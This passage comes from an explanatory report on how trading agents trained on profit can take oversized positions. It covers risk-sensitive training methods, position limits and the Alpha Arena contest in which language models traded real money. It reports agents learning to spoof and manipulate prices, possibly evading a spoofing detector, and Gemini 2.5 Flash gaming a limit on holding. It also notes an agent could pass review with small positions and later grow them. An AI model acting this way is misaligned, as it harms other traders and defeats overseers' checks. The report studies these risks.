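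Similar agents could cause such an error together, because they make similar forecasts and buy at similar times, which produces a smooth upward trend. The agents measure volatility around the average recent return, so a price that rose by the same percentage every day would appear to have no risk. Their positions would then grow to the model's hard leverage limit. If a shock then raised the volatility estimate back to 20%, each agent at a leverage of 5 would want to sell three quarters of its holdings, and their combined sales would push the price down further.

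Each step is plausible, but nobody can tell from the paper how large the effect would be. Lussange and colleagues found that crashes increased while volatility stayed flat, which is consistent with the effect, though their agents couldn't build up leverage. In addition, the agents in Qiu and Han's model learn from forecasting errors instead of a trading reward. The rule that sets their positions penalises risk, so if they became overleveraged, the cause would be a poor estimate of risk.

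### Profit from moving the price

A profit reward gives the same credit for a dollar earned by predicting a price rise as for a dollar earned by causing one. The reward measures only the agent's gain, so if manipulation earns more than skilful trading, the training algorithm reinforces manipulation.

An agent can profit from its own price impact. Suppose that an order for *v* units moves the price by √*v* dollars and fills at the price before the move. The price starts at $100. An agent buys one unit four times, paying $100, $101, $102 and $103, which raises the price to $104. It then sells all four units in one order at $104, making $10 without knowing anything about the asset. This works because four small purchases move the price more than one large sale does.

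Large orders usually get worse prices, which limits the size of the scheme. If each order costs an extra 0.25*v*² dollars, the agent's profit falls to $5. Making every order 2.25 times as large raises the profit to about $8.44, but still larger orders reduce it. The best position is therefore finite even for an agent that cares only about expected profit.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) proved the same result for a more general version of this market, then trained an agent with DDPG for 500 episodes. The agent had to start and finish with no inventory, could trade at most 15 units at a time, and observed only the time, the price and its inventory.

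The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one. In 1,000 tests at each of three levels of volatility, it made a small but statistically significant average profit at the low and medium levels. At medium volatility, it did better than a method that knew the correct form of the price response but had to estimate its size from data. This was true even when that method had ten times as much data. At the highest volatility, which the researchers based on Microsoft shares, none of the methods made a significant profit. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an agent could learn this scheme in a real market.

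The reward also casts doubt on whether the agent discovered manipulation by pursuing profit. The published formula is *S*ₜ*v*ₜ − κ*v*ₜ², where *S* is the price, κ sets the extra cost of large orders and a positive *v* is a purchase. The first term adds the price of whatever the agent buys, whereas a profit reward would subtract it. Buying until the final forced sale happens to be the profitable manipulation in this market, so the agent may have found it by following a reward for buying. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the formula determines the direction of trading. When they reversed the sign of the first term, bringing the reward closer to true profit, the agent sold first instead. That should be equally profitable in their model, but they don't report the profits.

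Another simulation produced repeated cycles of manipulation. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated a market with one institution and 20,000 small traders who followed recent price trends. The institution was trained by evolutionary search instead of standard reinforcement learning. Evolutionary search tests many versions of a policy and builds on the best.

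The institution bought for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days by trading with itself, sold for 130 days and waited for 28. It repeated this cycle about nine times in 2,000 days and earned 37.7% on average, while buying and holding lost 33.4%. Zhou and colleagues describe the reward as the final return in the main text, but mention a bonus for completing cycles in the supplement. When they removed the bonus and trained again, the cycles remained.

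The institution's own price impact also discouraged it from taking larger positions. It started with capital worth 25% of the shares available for trading, and its holdings peaked at about 14.6%. If both figures refer to the same pool of shares, the largest position would have cost less than 60% of its capital at the starting price. The agent therefore stayed well below full exposure, even though it maximised profit with no penalty for risk.

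Price impact weakens the incentive to use leverage, but an agent that is small relative to the market could still have a strong one. In separate training runs, the best returns Zhou and colleagues report were 312% with capital worth 2% of the market and 128% with capital worth 10%. The larger institution therefore earned about twice as much money as the smaller one, whereas without price impact it would have earned five times as much. The smaller institution could roughly double its profit, before interest, by borrowing enough to trade like the larger one.

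Both studies set prices with a formula, and both formulas allow an agent to profit from its own impact. If a real market doesn't respond the same way, the agent has only learned to exploit the simulator. Zhou and colleagues found that their model's price cycles could continue without the small traders, so the strategy doesn't depend on exploiting those traders' herding.

### An agent that learned to spoof

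In a market with an order book, every dollar gained by manipulation comes from another trader. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) uses such a market to study spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. For example, a trader who owns shares can place large buy orders just below the current price. Other traders see the apparent demand and bid the price up, and the spoofer then sells to them and cancels the orders. US law forbids spoofing but defines it by intent, which is hard to apply to a learning agent.

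Byrd's agent gained reward when it closed a position at a profit and lost reward when it closed one at a loss, with a small penalty for each message to the exchange. Byrd let it own only a fixed number of shares so that a larger bet couldn't look like better trading. The simulated market also contained 1,000 simple traders and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book.

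One version of the agent could only buy, sell or do nothing. Another could also place and cancel waiting orders, and its reward had no term for spoofing. A separate program, trained on a hand-written spoofing strategy, rated how closely sequences of 20 actions resembled spoofing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Spoofing score | Result for traders using the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
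| Can't place or cancel waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Smaller reward for suspicious profits | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Lower chance of suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The unrestricted agent learned to spoof because spoofing was the most profitable strategy available. Leverage can't explain its success, since the agent could own only a fixed number of shares. This result is stronger evidence of learned manipulation than the results from simulations with a price formula, but the fast traders were easy to fool because they followed a fixed rule. Real traders might stop responding to orders that kept disappearing.

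Spoofing also carried a risk that the limit on holdings didn't cover. The unrestricted agent occasionally suffered catastrophic losses, and Byrd suggests that these happened when other traders filled its fake orders before it could cancel them, leaving it with unintended holdings. A position limit would have to count unfilled orders as well as current holdings to control this risk.

The last two rows of the table show Byrd's remedies. One multiplied the reward for a profitable trade by 1 minus the spoofing score, and the other made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score. Both removed the catastrophic losses and kept the spoofing score low. But these agents still earned about 50 times as much as the one that couldn't place waiting orders, and the fast traders still lost about 50 times as much. The agents may have learned a form of manipulation that the detector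 didn't recognise, which Byrd concedes the method can't inhibit.

### Collusion and position size

Learning agents can also earn more by trading less aggressively. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated speculators who had private information and learned through trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. Without communicating, they learned to trade less than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high. In some markets, the threat of a price war sustained this behaviour. In noisier markets, the agents wrongly gave up on aggressive trading after a run of bad luck.

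Collusion of this kind makes positions smaller. Take the earlier signal that predicts a gain of 0.1%, in a market where a $1 million order raises the average price paid by 0.1%. If two agents trade on the signal at the same time and compete, each does best by ordering about $333,000 and earns $111. If they collude, each orders $250,000 and earns $125. With many competing agents, their total order approaches $1 million and their profit approaches zero. An agent may therefore take small positions because they are the most profitable for a colluding group, even if its reward doesn't account for risk.

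## Tests of risk-sensitive training, penalties and position limits

A designer can try to prevent oversized positions by changing the objective, adding penalties to the reward, or restricting the agent's trades regardless of the reward. Few tests of these methods use trading agents that can borrow. Much of the evidence comes from mazes and betting games, which at least make it easy to tell whether an agent has learned to avoid risk.

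### Mean minus variance and the exponential criterion

The simplest risk-sensitive objective scores total profit *R* at

E[*R*] − (κ/2) Var[*R*],

where κ sets the aversion to risk. Doubling a position doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the score peaks at a finite position. A penalty of this kind restrained Chaouki and colleagues' agents, though less reliably when rewards were noisy.

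A variance penalty applies to unusually large gains as well as losses. With κ at 0.04 per dollar, an agent would refuse a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $100, because the ticket adds $1 to the mean and $1.98 to the penalty.

The exponential criterion, also called entropic, gives large losses much more weight than large gains:

−(1/β) ln E[e^(−β*R*)].

Here β is the aversion to risk. RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research institute, notes that for small β this criterion is close to the mean adjusted for variance. The two differ when losses are rare and severe. Suppose an agent can sell insurance for $1.50 that has a one in 1,000 chance of paying out $1,000. With κ and β both at 0.005, selling it scores about −$2 under mean minus variance and −$26 under the exponential criterion.

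That protection depends on the simulator recording the whole loss. If the account can't fall below zero and the simulator counts only the first $100 of the payout, the exponential score becomes +$1.37 and the agent sells the insurance. Exponential utility can also be hard to learn from. In the coin-toss experiments, agents trained on it always learned to stake nothing.

### Training on the worst runs

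CVaR training looks only at bad outcomes. With *q* as the level that total reward falls below in a share α of runs, the objective is

CVaR = E[*R* | *R* ≤ *q*].

The standard algorithm runs the current policy many times and adjusts it to improve the worst fraction α of the runs. With 400 runs and α at 5%, it learns from only 20, so it needs about 20 times as much experience as ordinary training to learn from the same number of runs.

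The discarded runs may also be the ones that contain the solution. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, for up to 32 steps. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and deducts 32 points on average. The short path has the best average score, while a longer path around the guard has the best CVaR.

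During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its runs, but none of these runs was among the worst 5%. In most updates, every one of the worst runs reached neither the guard nor the target and scored exactly −32. The algorithm weights each of the worst runs by how far its score falls below *q*, so when they all have the same score, the weights are zero and the policy stops changing. Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches don't help. If a quarter of runs share the lowest score and training uses the worst 5% of 400 runs, the chance that the policy changes at all within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

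A trading simulator could easily create the same problem. If it records every bankruptcy as a loss of exactly $100, and more than 5% of runs go bankrupt, training on the worst 5% gives the agent no information about how to avoid bankruptcy. A reward that leaves out part of the loss would then also prevent risk-sensitive training from working.

Greenberg and colleagues changed standard CVaR training in two ways. Training starts with all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, while a separate sampling program makes dangerous conditions more common and weights the runs to correct for this. The agent learned the long path only when both changes were used. With gradual narrowing alone, it learned the risky shortcut, and with the sampling program alone, it failed to learn from successful runs. In a driving game, the full method cut the CVaR cost, measured over the worst 1% of runs, by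 28%, whereas standard CVaR training did worse than training that ignored risk.

The sampling program requires some control over the training conditions. A designer can make crashes more frequent in a synthetic market, but a replay of historical prices contains only the crashes that happened.

### Capping the score of good runs

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every run but limit how much a good one can count. Their agent maximises

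E[min(*R*, *C*)].

This provably produces a policy with the best possible CVaR if the cap *C* equals that policy's own value at risk. The designer rarely knows this number, so the program estimates it from the agent's results during training.

In one test by Mead and colleagues that resembles trading, an agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. It can stake up to 100% of its tokens on each bet. Staking everything each time maximises expected profit, but leaves the agent with 1,024 tokens 26% of the time and nothing otherwise. Standard CVaR training on the worst 20% of runs taught the agent to bet nothing. Betting nothing is safe but not optimal, since always staking a quarter of its tokens would gain the agent about 1.2 tokens on average even in the worst 20% of runs. Return capping beat the standard methods with all three starting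 caps tested.

In two mazes, the result depended heavily on the starting cap. A high starting cap led agents to settle on the risky shortcut, even when that cap was the theoretically correct value.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, retested these methods with only 20 runs per update. They add a second term to the objective, the average value at risk across the bad tail. In theory this equals CVaR, so the best policy doesn't change, but an agent can learn value at risk step by step from all its runs. In their maze, standard CVaR training failed, return capping found the safe path with only some random seeds, and their method found it reliably. The comparison may be unfair to return capping, because they gave it the theoretically correct cap, which had worked poorly in Mead and colleagues' mazes. They also leave open whether their value-at-risk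 updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

CVaR averages the results in the tail and ignores their spread, a weakness that better training doesn't remove. In the betting game, Mead and colleagues put the correct cap at a profit of 16 tokens, or 32 tokens in total. Every token up to 32 counts in full, so the best choice under this objective for an agent with 10 tokens and one bet left is to stake all 10. A CVaR objective can therefore favour the largest possible bet after a run of losses, provided the bet is favourable.

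### Learning to allow for estimation error

The usual precaution against an overestimated edge is to stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. In *The Reinforcement Learning Kelly Strategy*, Jiang, Saunders and Weng (2022) propose using reinforcement learning to find the strategy instead, and report that the learned strategy performed better in simulations.

Simulations suit training on log wealth because they can supply as much data as it needs. Lu's log-wealth agents needed far more data than real price histories provide, so a learned Kelly rule isn't obviously safer than halving the stake.

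### A penalty is a price

Many designers keep profit as the reward and subtract a penalty for risk. The agent will still take a risk if it expects the profit to exceed the penalty.

Bakshaev (2020), in *Market-making with reinforcement-learning (SAC)*, uses one of the steepest penalties in the literature. For a position of *q* units, a reference limit *Q*, a starting price *S*₀ and a weight γ, the agent loses

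γ*S*₀*Q*(e^(|*q*|/*Q*) − 1)

at each step. Bakshaev compares it to a spring that pulls the position back to zero unless holding it is "profitable enough". If the agent expects to gain μ per unit, its best position is

*q* = *Q* ln(μ/(γ*S*₀)),

or zero if μ is below γ*S*₀. Suppose *Q* is 100 shares and γ*S*₀ is $0.01.

| Expected gain per share | Best position | Expected profit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
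| $0.01 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $0.02 | 69 shares | $1.39 | $1.00 |
| $0.05 | 161 shares | $8.05 | $4.00 |
| $0.20 | 300 shares | $59.91 | $19.00 |

The agent exceeds the reference limit once it expects to gain more than about 2.7 cents a share, and holds three times the limit at 20 cents. The exponential penalty does slow the position's growth, because each doubling of the expected gain adds 69 shares instead of doubling the position, as it would under a squared penalty. But an agent that wrongly expects a large gain will still buy too much.

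Bakshaev also capped the size of each hedging trade and ended the simulation after large breaches of the limit. The agent learned to offset its clients' trades, though later in training its hedges sometimes swung between the largest permitted purchase and the largest permitted sale. The simulated price had no trend, so speculation could not make a profit on average, and the experiment doesn't test whether a strong profit opportunity would lead the agent to speculate despite the penalty.

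An agent may also find a position that the penalty doesn't cover. In a version with two assets, Bakshaev noticed that two large hedges could offset each other and make the portfolio's net value look small. He added a separate penalty for hedges that were too large or on the wrong side.

### Penalties on drawdown

A drawdown penalty can reduce drawdown but also make final wealth less valuable to the investor. In a simulated portfolio problem, *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) compared a strategy learned with such a penalty to the best strategy without one. With the penalty, the average drawdown, added up over time, was about 51% lower. The certainty equivalent of final wealth, the guaranteed amount the investor would value equally, fell from 1.61 to 1.45. Whether that is a good trade depends on the designer's preferences, which the penalty weight is supposed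 to express.

Choosing the weight is harder than it looks. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) gives a stock-trading agent the reward

0.0001 × (profit/starting wealth) − 0.1 × (drawdown)².

The weight on drawdown is 1,000 times the weight on profit, so if the program follows this formula, profit has little effect on the reward. One step at a drawdown of 1% cancels a profit of 10% of starting wealth, and one step at 10% cancels a profit of 1,000%.

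The penalty also recurs at every step until the account recovers, even if the agent holds cash. Ignoring the tiny profit term, the exposure that minimises the next expected penalty is roughly the drawdown times μ/σ². For an asset with a 5% return (μ) and 20% volatility (σ), that is 12.5% of peak wealth at a drawdown of 10%, and 25% at a drawdown of 20%. So the agent minimises its expected penalty by taking more risk as its losses deepen, which is probably the opposite of what the designer intended.

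*PPO-HRAP* (2026) penalises only increases in drawdown, so the agent isn't penalised again and again for the same drawdown. It also raises the penalty weight when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, is unusually high. The penalty is therefore weakest in calm markets, when an agent may build up the position that later loses money in a crisis.

### Letting the program set the price

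Constrained training adjusts the penalty weight automatically. The designer specifies a cost *C*, such as exposure or drawdown, and a limit *d* on its expected total. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of *J* − λ(*J*_C − *d*),

where *J* is the expected total reward and *J*_C the expected total cost. The agent trains on its reward minus λ times the cost, while the program tends to raise λ when the cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the cost is below. A larger expected profit leads to a higher price, so the agent can't outbid the penalty indefinitely. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method converges to the best policy that respects the constraint, given unlimited data.

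A profit reward makes this process unstable. Suppose expected profit is 5% times leverage, the simulator allows leverage of up to 20, and the designer wants an average of at most 2. The best leverage is 20 when λ, the penalty in percentage points per unit of leverage, is below 5, and zero when λ is above 5. The program can move λ back and forth across 5, so the agent may alternate between leverage of 20 and zero.

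Such an agent could still satisfy the constraint. If it uses leverage of 20 a tenth of the time and stays out of the market otherwise, its average leverage is 2 and its expected profit is the same as with a steady leverage of 2. A designer who wants to rule out extreme positions should therefore limit how often leverage exceeds 2, rather than its average.

The training program, not the agent, has to set the weight of a penalty. In *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025), an agent that quotes option prices is penalized for quotes that would let others make a riskless profit, and it chooses part of that penalty's weight. The paper concedes that immediate reward pushes this part towards zero, but argues that long-run reward can keep it positive. That requires the chosen weight to influence what happens later, because if it affects only the penalty, the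 agent's best choice is always zero.

### Limits that profit cannot outbid

A rule outside the reward can block a forbidden position rather than just penalize it. One method, masking, lets the agent choose only from actions that stay within the limit. Another lets the agent propose any position, then cuts it back to the limit if it is over. Cutting positions back can interfere with learning, as it did for Chaouki and colleagues' agents.

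A hard cap works even if the reward is wrong or the agent has learned badly. With leverage capped at 2, a sudden 10% fall costs at most 20% of the account. But the cap doesn't change the reward, so a profit-maximising agent will stay at 2 even when a smaller position would be better. For the asset with a 5% return and 20% volatility, an account at leverage 2 grows by 2% a year in the long run. If volatility doubles, the agent stays at 2 and the account shrinks by 22% a year.

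A limit can tighten as the account loses money. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a pessimistic return for each asset, equal to its recent average return minus κ times its recent volatility, and uses it to keep the predicted drawdown below a maximum. In a simple version of this rule, a leveraged account with a maximum drawdown of 10%, an average daily return of zero, a daily volatility of 1% and a κ of 2 would have a pessimistic return of −2%. The rule would allow leverage of up to 5 at the account's peak, but only about 2.6 after a 5% loss.

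The rule's protection depends on an accurate volatility forecast. If the market calms and measured volatility halves, the rule allows leverage of 10 when the account is at its peak. A 5% fall the next day would cost half the account, five times the maximum allowed drawdown.

### How a position limit can miss bankruptcies

An older simulation shows how much the details of a position limit matter. In *Models of Financial Markets with Extensive Participation Incentives*, Yeung, Wong and Zhang (2007) ran 10,000 simple trading programs on daily values of Hong Kong's Hang Seng Index from 1987 to 2007. Unlike modern reinforcement learning agents, each program had a small set of fixed, randomly chosen strategies and followed whichever had scored best so far. A program could hold only as many units of the index, long or short, as its wealth would buy.

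Every strategy also had to contain at least one decision to buy and one to sell. With this rule, no program went bankrupt under any of four methods of scoring the strategies. Without it, 0.7% to 4.7% went bankrupt, even though the wealth-based position limit still applied.

Yeung and colleagues explain that the rule had prevented programs from getting trapped in a losing position. The position limit apparently blocked new trades but didn't close old ones. A long position bought entirely with the program's own money can't lose more than it cost, so the bankruptcies must have come from short positions. A program that shorts the index with its whole wealth loses everything if the index doubles, and a strategy that never buys can't close the position. A limit on new trades therefore needs a rule for reducing existing positions, such as forced liquidation.

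Without the trading rule, the bankruptcy rate also depended on the scoring method. It was lowest, at 0.7%, when strategies were scored by the wealth they would have produced, and highest when they were rewarded for trading against the next price change. The trading rule eliminated bankruptcies under every scoring method.

The programs also tended to take large positions when the limits allowed them. The three most successful had built up large long positions before the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and lost heavily in the crash. In a separate market where the programs' own trades set the price, trend-followers repeatedly moved from the largest short position allowed to the largest long one, and stopped buying only when they reached the limit.

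### Training against an adversary

Robust training is meant to prepare the agent for a worse market than the one in its data. RBC Borealis describes a version in which the trading agent learns to earn a high average reward with low variance, while a second agent learns to disturb it in ways that lower the average and raise the variance.

The researchers compared this agent with one trained by a similar risk-averse method but without an adversary, both in a simulated market.

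| Test market | Sharpe ratio without adversarial training | Sharpe ratio with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary present | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Random traders added | 0.95 | 1.07 |

The robust agent had trained against the same adversary used in the first test, so its large improvement there is unsurprising. The gain against random traders is fairer evidence, but it is much smaller. The method has no convergence guarantee, and the Sharpe ratio doesn't measure the size of the agents' positions.

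Adversarial training doesn't fix a reward based only on profit. If the adversary can reduce an asset's average return from 5% to 3%, the agent's expected profit falls to 3% times its leverage, which is still highest at the position limit. Only an adversary strong enough to make the average return negative would change the agent's choice, and the agent would then stop trading. In this version, the agent has a reason to choose an intermediate position because the objective includes variance.

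### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to rewards the agent is unsure of. Several networks estimate the value of each action, and several annotators rate its reward. If the average estimate is *m* and *U* is a weighted sum of the disagreement among the networks and among the annotators, the action scores

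*m*/(1 + λ*U*).

Singha tested the method in grid worlds with trap squares that paid the agent a reward but harmed the true objective. In the largest comparison, an ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, and an agent with discounting visited them 274 times. An agent with constrained training visited them about 4,301 times, so the constraints didn't help. Constrained training controls only the costs the designer has specified, so a flaw in the reward can remain. The discounting agent's observed reward fell from 166 to 1.2, as expected when an agent gives up a false source of reward.

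Singha simulated the annotators and designed one to rate the traps erratically, which gave the method a signal that marked the flaw in the reward. A profit reward may give no such signal. Networks trained on the same rising prices could all predict that high leverage is profitable, and people need not disagree about how much money the agent made.

Under the formula, the largest position can still score highest. If estimated profit is *mL* and disagreement is *UL*, where *L* is leverage, the score is *mL*/(1 + λ*UL*), which levels off as leverage rises but never falls. The formula also shrinks uncertain losses. If λ times the disagreement is 1, an action with an estimated value of −10 scores −5, and the agent prefers it to a loss of 6 with no disagreement. Singha's guarantees about the score assume that estimated values aren't negative, but in trading they often are.

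### Fixing the reward or limiting the position

Unlike a limit, a better reward influences how much risk the agent takes within the permitted range. Changing the reward can also address behaviour that a position limit doesn't restrict, as damped profit did for market makers and removing the drift did for hedgers.

A reward has to accurately reflect the owner's preferences, the size of the losses and the cost of trading, and the agent then has to learn from it. The tests give many examples of that learning going wrong. Standard CVaR training taught an agent to refuse a bet it would win 80% of the time, and even with the right objective an agent may overestimate its edge. A position limit doesn't depend on the reward or on what the agent learns. The owner can also check the limit before the agent starts trading, whereas a flaw in a reward may appear only in a crash.

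The case for an independent limit is therefore stronger when the goal is to prevent ruin. The limit should apply to current holdings as well as new trades, and it should count offsetting positions and unfilled orders. Value-at-risk limits that apply only at the end of a period are a poor substitute because they can make the worst losses larger.

The designer still has to judge risk when setting the limit, and a leverage cap of 20 prevents very little on a bet whose growth-maximising leverage is 1.25. A tight cap does not make the reward safe either. If an agent with a supposedly risk-averse reward spends most of its time at the limit, the designer should suspect a fault in the reward or the agent's estimates, and test the agent in simulation with a higher cap before raising the cap on a real account.

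## Observation of agents trading real money

There is much less evidence from real accounts than from simulation. The best-documented case is Alpha Arena, a public contest in which language models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money and chose their own leverage. It offers some evidence about how much leverage a model takes when told to make a profit, but only weak evidence about reward misspecification, because the organiser did not train the models on their trading results.

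### The rules of Alpha Arena

The first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the American research lab Nof1, lasted from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how the lab gave $10,000 each to Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts track a coin's price, never expire, and let traders borrow or bet on a fall. The models could use leverage of up to 20 times, according to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 新浪网 (Sina).

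Every two or three minutes, Nof1's program sent each model the latest prices, some technical indicators and the state of its account. The model could open a position, close one or do nothing. For a new position, it chose the coin, direction, quantity and leverage, and set prices at which to take profit or limit losses. It received no news and no record of its earlier decisions. Its only goal was to maximise PnL (profit and loss), though Nof1 also gave it its Sharpe ratio to discourage reckless trading.

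These models were given instructions in a prompt rather than a reward function, and they did not change during the contest. If one of them borrowed heavily, the cause could be its general training, its price forecast or the wording of the prompt. Language models trained on market returns, like those of Sun and colleagues, would be a closer test of reward misspecification, but those models could not borrow.

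Nof1 also encouraged large bets. In early trials the models traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage, asking for fewer, larger positions, and tying the size of each position to the model's stated confidence. Nobody can tell from the contest how much the models would have borrowed without this encouragement.

### How much leverage the models used

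Nof1 published a detailed log of one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 19 October the model's account was worth $10,259 and already held $12,387 of the coin XRP. The model then bought 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, at the maximum leverage setting of 20. That setting determines the collateral for a single position, here about $3,300. The leverage of the whole account was about 7.7. By the next day the model had also bought ether and held $91,219 of coins on $12,296 of capital, a leverage of 7.4.

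Whether this was excessive depends on how well the model could predict the price. Its exit plan was to sell the bitcoin at $111,000, for a gain of about $1,840, or at $106,361, for a loss of about $1,030, a tenth of the account. A price with no trend would reach $111,000 first about 36% of the time. Ignoring fees, the other holdings and the risk of selling below the planned price, a bet of this size maximises growth if the true chance is 42%, and repeating it would shrink the account if the chance is below 39%.

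The model gave its confidence as 0.72. If that were a reliable probability, the Kelly fraction would be 56% of the account and the actual bet would look timid. If the model had no ability to predict bitcoin, the bet was far too large. (Bitcoin reached the upper level within 16 hours, but one win can't settle the matter.)

Qwen3-Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It also reported the highest confidence, but Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to trading performance. Since the prompt linked position size to confidence, some of Qwen3-Max's large bets may have come from overestimating its edge rather than the goal of maximising profit.

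Nof1 saw one model game a rule during development. Gemini 2.5 Flash could choose "hold" at most three times in a row, so it submitted a trivial change to its trading plan and then went back to holding. This resembles reward hacking, but the model was getting around a restriction rather than raising a reward, and it took no extra risk.

### Returns and later contests

Published results are consistent for the two winners but not for the four losers. The last column below uses the final balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

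| Model | Return according to Sina | Return from ForkLog's balances |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

The six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% on either set of figures. Fees, as well as leverage, may have contributed to the losses. Gemini paid fees on 238 trades, while Qwen made only 43 trades.

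The ranking is also poor evidence of skill. DeepSeek was up 120% after nine days, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*, but then lost more than half of its account by the end. Suppose an agent with no skill had held a position in a coin with 50% annual volatility, at a constant leverage of 7.4, for 17 days. In the model Peters used, the median account would lose 27% before fees, and about two thirds of accounts would finish between a 67% loss and a 62% gain. Every return in the table falls within that range. The models' leverage varied, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 17 days is too short to establish much at high leverage.

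Nof1 held a second round, called Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares and the Nasdaq index. Each model entered four contests with $10,000 in each: a baseline, a defensive version with strict stop-losses, one in which it could see its rivals' results, and one that encouraged high leverage. A Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit and that together the accounts lost about a third of their capital. According to Sina, Grok 4.20 did best, returning 34.59% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results and 12.11% across all four.

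The high-leverage contest is the most relevant here because, according to Sina, it relaxed the leverage limit. Neither article reports that contest's results separately, so the overall loss doesn't show whether the models borrowed more when they could, or whether borrowing increased their losses. Azhang did tell Bloomberg that Qwen was comfortable taking risks with a lot of leverage.

Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. Sina reports that Nof1 plans to focus on its own models and eventually wants to use feedback from real markets for reinforcement learning. That would test reward misspecification much more directly, but it would be expensive, because Lu's simulated agents needed the equivalent of thousands of years of daily prices to learn a good policy, and each mistake in a real market costs money.

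### What banks, funds and brokers disclose

Financial firms use language models widely, but mostly not to make trading decisions. Quantitative funds use them to read news, hedge funds to draft memos and banks to detect fraud, but firms generally keep a person involved when trading real money, according to ThinkAdvisor.

Broad claims about adoption should be treated with caution. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that systems of several reinforcement learning agents now replicate and enhance how institutions trade. Their survey reviews research papers rather than counting systems in use. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, that claims of AI adoption deserve "a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition of it.

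A bank that uses reinforcement learning agents may give them a job that limits their positions. An agent that executes share orders, for example, decides when and how to trade, but the client has already decided how much to buy or sell. A flaw in its reward would be more likely to lead to trades at poor prices than to extreme leverage.

Retail trading agents are easier to observe. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts for them by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026). Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the terms of five platforms and finds that all of them leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer. Robinhood requires a separately funded account for the agent, which limits how much money the agent can reach but doesn't by itself limit leverage within the account.

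Some of the designs that developers copy have no limits outside the model. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic trading agents, seven of which had released code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. None included code for placing real orders either, so anyone who deploys one must write that code and could add a limit there. The paper also cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72% of US banks had no emergency shutdown or failure-reporting procedure for their AI models. That figure covers AI models in general, and a bank without an emergency shutdown may still cap its traders' positions.

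### A $250,000 mistake

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but instead sent everything it held, which by the bot's own account was worth about $250,000. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

This was an execution error rather than reward hacking, since giving away the whole account would score badly under a profit reward or almost any other. A limit on the size of transfers would have prevented it, but a better reward function or a cap on leverage would not have.

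To trace a loss to a reward function, an investigator would need to know what the reward was, whether the agent's position scored well under it, and whether training had made such positions more common. A large loss alone doesn't show any of this, because the agent might have made a bad forecast or a sound bet that happened to lose.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, name reward hacking and market manipulation among the risks of AI agents in finance. They argue that current rules for managing model risk assume that a model stays the same after a firm validates it. An agent that keeps learning might pass its review while taking small positions, then learn to take larger ones. The paper illustrates its proposed controls with agents that learn to spoof, as Byrd's agent did in simulation.

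### What the Bank of England has warned about

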